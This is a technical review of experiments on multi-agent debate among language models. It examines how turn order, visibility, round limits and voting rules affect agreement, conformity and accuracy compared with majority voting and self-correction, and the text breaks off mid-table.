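# Whether the rules of procedure matter in multi-agent debate

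## What the rules of a debate are, and how their effect can be isolated

In multi-agent debate, a program puts the same question to several agents, shows them each other's arguments, lets them revise or argue on, and ends with one answer. An agent is one instance of a language model, with its own prompt and message history. The rules make up the debate's procedure, which many papers call the protocol. They set who writes when, what each agent sees, how long the debate lasts, which points an agent must answer and how the final answer is reached. Researchers have tried debate on arithmetic, graduate-level science, medical exams and moral dilemmas. They still dispute whether the rules determine how well it works, or whether several agents would do about as well under almost any rules.

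In a solver debate, the agents try to answer the question themselves, and the procedure combines their final answers. In a judged debate, the agents argue for competing answers, and a separate human or model judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed judged debate in 2018 as a way for people to verify the accuracy and safety of powerful AI systems.

### The design of Du and colleagues

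The standard solver debate comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024; preprint May 2023). Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, still call it the canonical baseline. Each agent first answers the question alone. A program then pastes the other agents' full responses, including their reasoning, into each agent's context and asks it to answer again, using those solutions "as additional information". This step can repeat. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer stands. In the main experiments, three copies of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, debated for two rounds, for a total of six model calls per question.

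In one of their worked cases, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 2 immediately calculates the correct answer of 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in total. Agent 1 treats the number of rubies as unknown, tries some values and arrives at 225. After reading agent 2's solution, it adopts the figure of 140 rubies but mistakenly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560. Only in the third round does it answer 595, adding that it agrees with the other agent. We can't tell from that message whether agent 1 found its own mistake or just went along. Conformity means adopting an answer because others hold it, rather than because of their reasons, and it can go unnoticed when the final answer is correct.

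Du and colleagues compared debate with two simpler methods. In self-correction, which they call reflection, a single agent revises its own answer without seeing any others; for maths questions, they prompted it to double-check. In a majority vote, agents answer without communicating and the most common answer is chosen. They used six voters to match the six calls of a debate. Debate did better than both methods in their tests, though later comparisons with voting have cast doubt on how much the exchange itself adds.

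Methods that make the same number of model calls can still use different numbers of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On chess-move questions, the debates generated about 200 tokens per question and the vote 49. On grade-school maths, the debates generated fewer tokens than the vote, 524 compared with 660. These counts exclude the tokens that agents read, and debaters read many more than voters.

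### The rules that can vary

Du and colleagues chose a rule for almost everything a debate procedure can specify, including some points they had no particular reason to discuss.

| Rule | What it settles | Setting in Du and colleagues' main experiments | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of turns | Who writes when | All agents at once (simultaneous turns) | One after another, in a fixed, shuffled or ranked order (sequential turns) |
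| Visibility | Which messages an agent sees before it writes | The others' full responses from the previous round | The current round only; the whole history; some agents only; answers without reasoning; nothing |
| Number of rounds | When the exchange stops | Two | A larger fixed number; a stop at agreement, with a cap |
| Length | How much an agent may write | No word limit in the arithmetic and maths prompts | A cap on tokens or sentences; a set number of fields |
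| Required replies | Which points an agent must answer | None (a free-form exchange) | A stance on a specific opposing claim, in the strictest form the strongest one (forced engagement) |
| Decision rule | How individual answers become one | The majority answer | Unanimity; an average; a judge's choice |

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put solver debate into a compact notation. For a question $x$, agent $i$ gives a first answer $y_{i,0}$. In round $t$ it sees the answers that its neighbours $N(i)$ gave one round earlier (the neighbours include the agent itself) and responds:

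$$y_{i,t} = D\left(x; \{y_{j,t-1} : j \in N(i)\}\right)$$

After $T$ rounds, a voting function $V$ picks the final answer from $y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{n,T}$, where $n$ is the number of agents. With $T = 0$ this is a majority vote. Each rule in the table corresponds to part of this notation. Visibility is $N(i)$, the decision rule is $V$, and length limits and required replies are part of $D$, in practice set in the prompt. The subscript $t-1$ reflects the order of turns. With simultaneous turns an agent sees only the previous round, while with sequential turns it also sees $y_{j,t}$ from every agent that has already written in the current round.

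Papers count rounds differently, so their debate lengths are easy to misread. A turn is one message by one agent, and a round is complete when every agent has had its turn, so the independent answers form round 1. Du and colleagues count this way. Choi and colleagues start from zero, so their $T = 2$ is a three-round debate by Du and colleagues' count. Wang and Yang call a debate "one-round" when Du and colleagues would call it two rounds.

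Counting the round-1 answers of a simultaneous debate gives a majority vote, but a sequential debate has no equivalent because only its first message is independent of the others. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran debates in which three agents wrote one after another for four rounds, so they had to collect each model's standalone answers separately.

A "time limit" in this field is usually a cap on rounds or tokens, because a model's writing speed depends on the hardware and on how many other users it serves. *HEDGE* (2026), for instance, gives three to six agents at most 15 rounds in a fixed order. If one agent refutes another, the simulator opens a side discussion to resolve the conflict. This discussion counts as one round, so open disagreement leaves fewer rounds for everything else. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and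 van Nuenen, 2025), a debate ends as soon as the agents agree, or after four rounds, so the cap only affects the questions on which agents keep disagreeing.

### Two rival claims, and the comparison that separates them

One claim is that several opposing agents will expose errors under any reasonable procedure, as long as each can see where the others differ. This has a little support from Du and colleagues, who paraphrased their debate prompts and found that accuracy on arithmetic and grade-school maths stayed about the same. However, rewording a prompt is a much smaller change than changing who speaks when. The rival claim is that the outcome depends on the rules, and that the same agents will correct each other under one procedure and mislead each other under another.

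Most published results can't isolate the effect of the rules. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) points out that researchers usually hold the procedure fixed and vary the models. An experiment that isolates the effect of a rule changes only that rule and keeps the models, the questions, the number of calls and, roughly, the number of tokens the same. If accuracy changes, the rule matters, at least for those models.

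Xu and colleagues come close to this ideal. Their teams consist of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, and the only thing that changes is whether the stronger one writes first or last. They repeat the comparison for ten pairs of models on four sets of questions, which gives 40 matched cells. The agent that writes first has more influence on the final answer, and accuracy is lower when the stronger model writes last. Changing the order also changes what the agents write afterwards, so the experiment measures the total effect of order, not the effect of position alone.

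Other rules are harder to change one at a time. Zargari Marandi had three small models forecast the effect of news events on US inflation, in 100 matched runs per procedure. One procedure ranked the agents by quality, tended to let higher-ranked agents write earlier, and silenced the lowest-ranked agent in the second round. It produced by far the most convergence between forecasts, but it both changed the order and removed a turn. With one agent silent, the final spread may also have been calculated from two forecasts instead of three, which could narrow it even if no agent was persuaded.

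His comparison also had an arm in which agents never saw each other's messages. On his measure, 0 means the forecasts did not converge at all and 1 means the disagreement vanished. The isolated agents scored 0.33 and agents who read the previous round's messages scored 0.36, a difference well within what chance could produce. Without the isolated arm, a reader would probably have attributed all of the 0.36 to the debate.

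Minor details of procedure can matter as much as the main rule. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) keeps Du and colleagues' prompts, draws the questions once and reuses them in every arm, and always breaks tied votes in favour of the answer that comes up first. Xu and colleagues count a debate without a majority as wrong, which hardly affects their results because 99.9% of their debates produced a majority. In an experiment where 15% of debates end without one, the same choice could change accuracy by several points.

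Small samples also limit which effects an experiment can detect. Du and colleagues tested arithmetic and grade-school maths on 100 questions each. At 85% accuracy the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 100}$, about 3.6 percentage points, so two such results, treated as independent, must differ by about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Asking both arms the same questions reduces the required difference somewhat, but a small experiment that finds no effect of a rule still rules out only a large effect.

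Wang and Yang compare their structured procedure with a "free-form debate" baseline, but that baseline has three agents, one exchange of fixed length, simultaneous turns and a majority vote. The agents are free only in what they write. The same is true of nearly any experiment built on Du and colleagues' design. So a finding that a new rule adds nothing to free-form debate means that it adds nothing to a procedure that already has most of its rules. Researchers seldom test a wholly unregulated exchange, in which agents could write whenever and as often as they liked, so there is little evidence about how bad that would be.

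### An illustration

Another question from Du and colleagues illustrates the rival claims. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% complete, a forced restart takes 20 minutes, and she then has to start the download over. The right answer is 160 minutes (40 + 20 + 100). Anyone who forgets that the first 80 GB are lost gets 120. Suppose that, answering alone, agents 1 and 2 would say 120 (A) and agent 3 would say 160 (B). The question is real, but the agents' reactions below are assumptions made for illustration.

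With simultaneous turns and a vote, all three agents post their answers and then read each other's. Agents 1 and 2 each see one other A and one B, while agent 3 sees two As. If the agents give weight to the majority answer, agent 3 switches to A and the debate ends A, A, A. If no agent switches, A still wins by two votes to one. For B to win, at least one of the A agents has to switch to B despite the majority for A.

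If agent 3 writes first, agent 1 reads an argument for 160 (answer B) before it has committed to an answer, and with no majority against B. If it accepts the argument, agent 2 then reads two messages in favour of B and follows, so the debate ends B, B, B. The same readiness to follow produces A, A, A if agents 1 and 2 write first. Whoever sets the order does not know which agent is right, and a random order puts agent 3 first only one time in three.

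The final variant returns to simultaneous turns but requires every agent that holds A to rebut the argument for B in round 2. Agents 1 and 2 must now address the fact that the download begins again from the start. If they look for a flaw, find none and switch, B wins unanimously. But they may instead write something that only looks like a rebuttal, and having written it, they may hold on to A more firmly than before. Then the wrong answer wins two to one again.

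The agents are identical in all three versions. The outcome depends on the rule and on how models react to it, and only experiments can show how models react.

### Behaviour, agreement and accuracy

A rule can change how agents behave, whether they end up agreeing, and whether the final answer is right. In the illustration, agents in a debate that ends A, A, A all agree on a wrong answer, so agreement and accuracy must be measured separately.

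Several of the cleaner experiments do not measure accuracy. Zargari Marandi counts how often agents refer to each other (behaviour) and measures how far their forecasts converge (agreement). Sachdeva and van Nuenen had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from an internet forum, which have no official right answer. With simultaneous turns, GPT-4.1 revised its verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas, depending on its opponent. With sequential turns, it conformed strongly to verdicts that others had already given. This is good evidence that the order of turns changes behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts got any better.

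In studies that measure accuracy, it does not reliably rise with agreement. Du and colleagues tried two debate prompts, one of which made agents quicker to adapt to the others. After three rounds on grade-school maths, agents agreed 96.1% of the time with that prompt and 92.3% with the other, but the other prompt led to better final answers.

Wang and Yang found that changing the rules affected agreement between agents much more than accuracy. They required agents to back each claim with a named medical fact and to take an explicit stance on a claim by another agent. This used the same number of calls as free-form debate and about 9% more tokens. On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 15.2% of free-form debates ended with every agent giving a different answer, compared with 0.4% under the new rules. The agents' reasoning also became far more alike. Accuracy was 2.4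 points lower under the new rules, but the difference was not statistically significant.

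## Debate compared with voting and with working alone

A solver debate collects several answers, which a vote can combine, and it also lets the agents read each other's answers before the final vote. Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from the effect of the exchange by counting the votes twice, once on the agents' first answers and again after the exchange. The agents were five copies of the same small model. They wrote simultaneously, and no rule required them to respond to any particular point. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, grade-school maths, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and picking the more helpful or harmless of two responses.

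| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two exchanges, every agent sees all others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Two exchanges, each agent sees only some others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two exchanges through a central agent that combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting on the first answers scored 4.9 points higher than a single agent with Qwen and 10.4 points higher with Llama. Two exchanges in which each agent saw every other agent's responses then lowered the scores by about three points and raised the number of model calls per question from five to fifteen.

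Much of the loss from debating comes from maths. On arithmetic, the Qwen vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Without the two maths benchmarks, the difference is small, with the Qwen debate 1.3 points ahead of the vote and the Llama debate 1.4 points behind. Choi and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer benchmarks. After two exchanges of this kind, both models scored within about a point of the vote.

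Earlier work found that debate beats voting, perhaps partly because of how programs extracted the final answer from each response. When Choi and colleagues scored Qwen agents on grade-school maths with Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate got 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate got 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Choi and colleagues also cite *If Multi-Agent Debate Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that debate does not consistently beat single-agent methods and sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones.

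### Why reading other answers may not help on average

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a simple model of belief. Each agent holds a count for each possible answer. If the right answer has a count of 6 and all the counts add up to 10, the agent gives that answer with probability 0.6, which is its "belief". (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution shaped by the counts, then draws its answer from those probabilities.) For each answer the agent reads from another agent, it adds one to that answer's count.

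Let $a$ be the agent's counts on the right answer, $S$ its total counts and $p = a/S$ its belief. If it reads $n$ answers and $c$ of them are right, its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{a + c}{S + n}.$$

If each of those answers is right with the same probability $p$, the expected value of $c$ is $np$. Since $a = pS$, it follows that

$$E[p'] = \frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Any one agent's belief will change, but the average change is zero.

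Take the agent with 6 of 10 counts on the right answer, and let it read two peers who are each right with probability 0.6:

| What the two peers answer | Probability | New belief | New belief if right answers count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.36 | 8/12 = 0.667 | 10/14 = 0.714 |
| One right | 0.48 | 7/12 = 0.583 | 8/13 = 0.615 |
| Neither right | 0.16 | 6/12 = 0.500 | 6/12 = 0.500 |
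| Expected belief | | 0.600 | 0.633 |

The last column shows how procedure could matter. A rule that leads agents to give more weight to right answers than to wrong ones would raise expected belief, even though no agent knows which answers are right. Rules that require agents to answer opposing arguments are one attempt at this. If wrong answers count double instead, perhaps because they come with more confident reasoning, expected belief falls to 0.567. A rule that only makes agents easier to persuade does not change expected belief.

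Even if each agent's expected belief stays constant, exchanging answers can change how often the majority is right. If three such agents vote straight away, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each agent first adds all three answers to its counts, including its own, as in Choi and colleagues' version of the model, all three then hold the same belief, and a new vote is right 64.6% of the time. The exchange makes the vote slightly less accurate because the agents now tend to be wrong together. If right answers count double, the new vote is right 70.5% of the time.

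Choi and colleagues tested a bias toward correct answers by using the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five exchanges, Qwen averaged 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in the ordinary debate. That probably overstates what any real procedure could do, since the agents get several attempts and always keep a correct answer. Two other versions favor the majority answer and don't need the answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous majority. In the other, it adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Both averaged about 76% after two exchanges, which is better than the ordinary debate but just below the plain vote.

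### What the theorem needs

The most important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a sound derivation counts no more than a lucky guess. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the usual case for debate is that agents can tell a good argument from a bad one.

The theorem also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds for identical agents that all see each other, and for agents that see only their own previous answers. It can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and see only their neighbours. The analysis covers only simultaneous turns.

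When agents differ in ability, the outcome depends on which agents change their beliefs less during debate. Suppose a strong agent has 18 of 20 counts on the right answer and two weak agents have 4 of 10 each. After one exchange, the average expected belief rises from 0.567 to 0.578, because the strong agent's larger total makes its belief change less. If the strong agent instead has 9 of 10 counts and the weak agents have 8 of 20 each, their initial beliefs are the same, but the average falls to 0.556. Mixing strong and weak agents therefore helps in this model only if the better-informed agents are also the ones that change their beliefs less.

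Choi and colleagues tested whether real agents behave this way by rerunning the next exchange five times on formal-logic questions. The resulting mean accuracy was within 2.4 points of the current one in all six comparisons. Over longer debates, mean accuracy per agent was mostly flat, though on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% for Qwen between rounds 1 and 5. These measurements may also miss an earlier drop, because round 1 in their notation is the first exchange. On arithmetic, the average Qwen agent scored 54.0% in that round, whereas single Qwen agents scored 81.4%. If the single-agent figure is a fair guide to the agents' first answers, most of the loss in accuracy happened during the first exchange.

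### Ten agents who never meet

A vote on first answers gives agents no chance to reconsider. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between debate and agents that revise alone the same number of times. Teams of ten identical agents answered in three rounds and then voted. In the debate arm, each agent saw the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In the self-correction arm, each agent got the same revision prompt but saw only its own previous answer. In a "noise" arm, each agent saw coherent reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether extra text alone changes the result.

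The maths problems came from GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into grade-school questions. The other test consisted of multiple-choice questions from hard subjects such as college physics and econometrics.

| Test and model | One agent, one pass | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Maths, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
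| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Multiple choice, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, although the two Llama differences are not statistically significant. Du and colleagues had found the opposite, but their self-correction baseline was a single agent, so only the debate had the benefit of a vote. The noise result for Qwen counts most against debate, because agents did better after reading solutions to other problems than after reading solutions to their own. This may be partly because the unrelated solutions contained useful arithmetic patterns.

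These results also suggest that voting does not account for all of the gains. On the maths problems, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer in round 1 on only 39.7% of questions. A vote in that round could not have scored higher, yet the debate ended at 58.8% and self-correction at 61.0%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from revising. This doesn't fit the martingale model, in which the accuracy of an agent that reads only its own answers also stays the same on average. Revising may have helped because the first prompt allowed four lines of working, so a second pass gave the agent more room to calculate.

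Debate did increase agreement. On the maths problems, 83.5% of Qwen agents shared the most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after self-correction. Qwen's debate accuracy did not rise above self-correction even when each agent saw only two or four peers. Debate used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because agents had to read so much.

Ministral's collapse in maths deserves less weight than the size of the drop suggests, because the token limit may have cut its answers short. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that, with a limit of 350 tokens per turn on the multiple-choice test, reading its peers' answers made Ministral write so much that most of its answers were cut off. They raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for that test but kept 350 for maths. Their p-values also look too low. Ministral's multiple-choice gap is ten answers out of 300. The test they name cannot give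 a p-value below about 0.004 for a gap that size, but they report 0.002. They may have counted each agent's answer separately, although agents' answers are not independent after a debate.

### Equal limits on tokens

A debate with more calls or longer answers than the method it is compared with may do better simply because it uses more computation. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave every method the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question. A single agent could use them all, three voters could use 320 each, and two debaters divided them among first answers, rebuttals, closing statements and a moderator's verdict.

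Debate scored highest in one of four combinations of model and test. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require chaining several facts from given passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with voting, while Ministral-3-8B scored 47.0% with debate and 49.0% with voting. In grade-school maths, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting. Ministral scored higher with debate (79.3%) than with voting (74.7%), but a single answer from one agent scored higher than both (90.7%).

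The equal token ceiling may have favoured debate in one comparison and voting in another. Debate's one win, with Llama on MuSiQue, came with about twenty times as much output as voting (a median of 518 tokens against 26). In maths, each debater had only 192 tokens for its first solution, so some of Llama's deficit there may be due to a lack of space for working rather than to the exchange between debaters.

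The counts behind Llama's MuSiQue result look much like the martingale model: large movements in both directions that nearly cancel. Debate rescued 47 questions that the vote got wrong and spoiled 37 that the vote got right. The balance depended on how far the three voters had disagreed:

| Votes before the debate (Llama, MuSiQue) | Questions | Rescued by debate | Spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|
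| All three the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three votes differ, there is no majority for debate to overturn, so debate can do little harm. Hu and colleagues therefore tried a rule that starts a debate only in that case. It beat the best fixed method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain is statistically significant. The rule also misses 31 of the 47 rescues. A perfect selector, which always picked a method that happened to be right, would have gained about 14 points for each model. Some of that gain is luck, because several attempts at a hard question will sometimes produce the right answer whatever the method.

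Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited thinking tokens instead, meaning the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. Two debaters answered independently and criticised each other, and an aggregator then gave the final answer. Averaged over four models and two sets of multi-step factual questions, the results were as follows:

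| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, models hardly produce any useful reasoning under either method, so debate's lead at that budget is weak evidence about normal use. At larger budgets the single agent is ahead, but its lead nearly disappears at the largest one. These are averages, and results differ between models. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a distilled DeepSeek model scored about nine points lower with debate than as a single agent (31.5% against 40.7%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three points higher with debate (44.4% against 41.3%). Gemini's single agents often stopped thinking well before the limit, and a prompt that encouraged longer thinking closed part of the gap at some of the larger budgets.

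Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that agents pass on. Since $M$ is produced from $C$, the data processing inequality of information theory gives

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any.

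The inequality is correct, but it applies to an ideal reader who extracts everything the context contains. A maths question already determines its answer, so a peer's worked solution adds no new information. Models still get such questions wrong, though, and the solution may help them calculate. Tran and Kiela accept that real models use their context imperfectly. When they corrupted much of the context, a multi-agent pipeline overtook the single agent in some conditions, but the agents in that pipeline passed subtasks along a chain and did not debate.

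### Echoes and mixed teams

In Choi and colleagues' model, each answer adds one count. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, published in 2024, describe a stronger pull towards the majority. They assume that an agent infers some underlying idea $\theta$ from what it reads and then writes an answer based on it. For a question $x$ and messages $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the probability of a new answer $z'$ is

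$$P(z' \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto \sum_{\theta} P(z' \mid \theta)\, P(x \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

Without the product at the end, the expression describes how the agent would answer alone. Each message multiplies the weight of every idea by the message's probability under that idea. If a message is twice as likely under idea A as under idea B, one copy doubles the odds in favour of A and five copies multiply them by 32. With enough similar messages, the question has almost no effect on the answer.

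Estornell and Liu also derive that the chance of another round changing the most likely idea approaches zero as the number of identical agents grows. They further derive that if some agents share a misconception, expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as the number of those agents rises. Adding copies of the same model does not fix this, since they probably learned the same misconception from the same data. In an experiment with eleven prepared responses, models became more likely to repeat an answer as more of the responses contained it.

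The proposed remedies change what agents read between rounds. A program drops near-duplicate responses, keeps those most relevant to the question, and has a model list and correct the errors in them. With six copies of Llama-3-8B, this raised accuracy on high-school exam questions from 70% to 75%, but the correction step adds model calls, so extra computation may explain some of the gain. The experiments also lack a majority-vote baseline. Six GPT-3.5 agents improved on arithmetic from 53% alone to 88% after debate, and it is unclear how much of that gain a vote would have achieved.

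Estornell and Liu's results for ordinary debate give little support to simply mixing models as a way to counter shared misconceptions, even though different models should make different mistakes. They tested three mixed pairings on four benchmarks, and the mixed team never beat the better of the two single-model teams. For example, a team of three GPT-3.5 and three Llama-3 agents scored 76% on arithmetic, compared with 88% for six GPT-3.5 agents and 33% for six Llama-3 agents. These models differ greatly in ability, so the results are weaker evidence about teams of equally strong but different models.

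Giving copies of one model different personas did not clearly help either. In Choi and colleagues' test, a team with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% on medical questions after two exchanges and 82.4% by voting, a difference of five questions. In maths, the score of a team with roles such as lawyer and economist fell from 93.7% to 80.3%.

### How far the comparisons reach

The evidence against debate is strongest for free-form exchange among copies of the same small model. There, voting, either directly or after several independent revisions, is usually at least as accurate and takes less compute. The evidence is weaker for capable models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in any of these comparisons, debate sometimes beat the single agent. But more capable agents are not necessarily more independent. In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, a 32-billion-parameter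 Qwen model adopted the majority answer 95.4% of the time, more than any of the smaller models. That figure includes cases where the majority was right, so it does not measure conformity alone.

The comparisons also provide little evidence about which rules would help. Hu and colleagues required debaters to write rebuttals, and Tran and Kiela required them to criticise each other, but neither experiment included the same debate without that requirement. The closest comparison is with an arm of Tran and Kiela's experiment in which agents worked independently and a judge picked the best answer. At 1,000 thinking tokens, debate scored 38.8% and this arm scored 33.3%; at 10,000, both scored 42.0%. The two arms also differed in how randomly the agents sampled their answers, so the gap at 1,000 tokens cannot be attributed to the criticism alone.

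## Who speaks when, and what each agent sees

The evidence on turn order and on what each agent sees is some of the cleanest, because an experimenter can change either one without changing the models or the questions. Xu and colleagues ran the largest experiment on turn order. They studied it partly because the first person to speak in a human group often has an outsized influence.

### The strong agent first or last

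Xu and colleagues paired each of five weaker models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and Ministral 14B) with each of two stronger ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. In every round, the two weak agents wrote one after the other, and the strong agent wrote either first or last. Each agent read the whole debate so far. The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA cover many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AQuA-RAT has algebra word problems.

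They measured influence against the models' standalone answers. Let $a_S$ be the strong model's, $a_W$ the weak model's, and $a_F$ the final answer of the debate. The strong agent's influence is

$$P\left(a_F = a_S \mid a_S \neq a_W,\ a_F \in \{a_S, a_W\}\right).$$

This measure is how often the strong model's answer wins, and it counts only questions where the two models start out disagreeing and one of their answers prevails. About 45% of questions met both conditions.

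| Benchmark | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The strong agent had more influence when it wrote first in all 40 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Accuracy was higher in 30 of them, lower in eight and the same in two. The average gain in accuracy (2.3 points) is much smaller than the gain in influence (21 points), partly because influence is measured only on the 45% of questions with a clear winner. Even on those questions, a win for the strong agent's answer doesn't raise accuracy if both agents were wrong, and lowers it if the weak agent was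 right.

Both orders beat a single answer from the strong model, which scored 62.3%. That is a weak baseline for a procedure with twelve messages, and the experiment does not include a comparison with a majority vote among several copies of the strong model.

The disadvantage of writing last was smaller when the strong model was much better than the weak one. With an average gap in ability, writing last reduced influence by 21 points, and each additional point of gap made that drop about 0.4 points smaller. The loss in accuracy did not change measurably with the gap.

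A debate can miss a right answer that one of its agents would have given alone. In one debate, the question asks what determines the dimensions of a machine key, the piece of metal that locks a wheel to its shaft. Alone, the strong model correctly answers that it is the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, both weak agents answer first and say it is the thickness of the key. The strong agent then gives the same answer in its first message, and nobody mentions the shaft's diameter in any of the four rounds.

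This example also points to a limit of the design. A strong agent that writes last probably faces two agents that already agree, since the second weak agent is a copy of the first and has read its message. Putting the strong agent in the middle would help separate the benefit of writing first from the difficulty of facing a majority, but Xu and colleagues did not test that order.

### Repairing the order with a less agreeable agent

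They did test whether changing the agents' manner could make up for a bad order. With the strong agent last, they gave some agents a personality prompt. Agents prompted for low agreeableness were to challenge flaws in others' reasoning directly and keep their answers unless they saw strong counter-evidence, while those prompted for high agreeableness were to accommodate others and favour compromise.

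| Prompt, with the strong agent last | Change in strong agent's influence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | +12.6 | +0.8 |

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered about 45% of the influence it had lost by writing last and about 70% of the lost accuracy. In the debate about the machine key, the less agreeable strong agent stuck with the shaft's diameter, and both weak agents switched to it in round 2. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well gave the strong agent even more influence but lowered accuracy again, so the weak agents seem to improve accuracy when they are free to disagree.

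The repaired debates scored 68.1%, slightly below the 68.8% the same teams scored when the strong agent wrote first. Both remedies require knowing which agent is stronger. Xu and colleagues didn't test the prompt on a strong agent that wrote first, so it's unclear whether low agreeableness corrects for the speaking order or would help a strong agent in any position.

The wording probably matters too. One pair, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, was also tested with a shorter prompt that specified low agreeableness without explaining what that meant. Accuracy was 74.2%, compared with an average of 74.4% without any personality prompt. This pair had little influence left to recover, but the result suggests that much of the longer prompt's effect comes from its explicit instruction to hold out for strong evidence. Prompts for high extraversion made messages longer but did not consistently give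 those agents more influence.

### Why the last message can also win

An experiment with simultaneous turns seems to contradict the finding that the first speaker wins. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used Du and colleagues' design with ten agents and varied only the order in which the other agents' answers appeared in each agent's prompt. In one arm, the experimenters used the answer key to put the correct answers last.

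This raised accuracy, sometimes by a lot. On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% with the correct answers last and 70.4% with the ordinary arrangement. GPT-4o mini gained 3.2 points from 87.2%, while a larger Qwen model already at 94.0% gained nothing. To check that the order mattered rather than the correctness of the answers, Zhang and colleagues took 40 correct answers and added wrong ones after them. About 20 wrong answers were enough to overturn the result half the time, even though the correct answers still outnumbered them two to one. Agents tended to favour whichever answers came later, right or wrong.

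Xu and colleagues point out that the two experiments vary different things. In the simultaneous debate, all the agents write their answers before reading any others, so rearranging the answers changes only how one reader weighs them. In the sequential debate, the order also determines what later agents write. By the time the third agent reads the first agent's message, the second agent may already have repeated it, in which case the most recent message also supports the first speaker.

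A made-up rule shows that the same bias towards recent messages can produce both results. Suppose two weak agents privately favour A and a strong agent favours B. Each agent gives a weight of 3 to the last message it reads, and a weight of 1 each to its private answer and every earlier message. It then states the answer with the larger total.

| Procedure | How the agents weigh the answers | Outcome |
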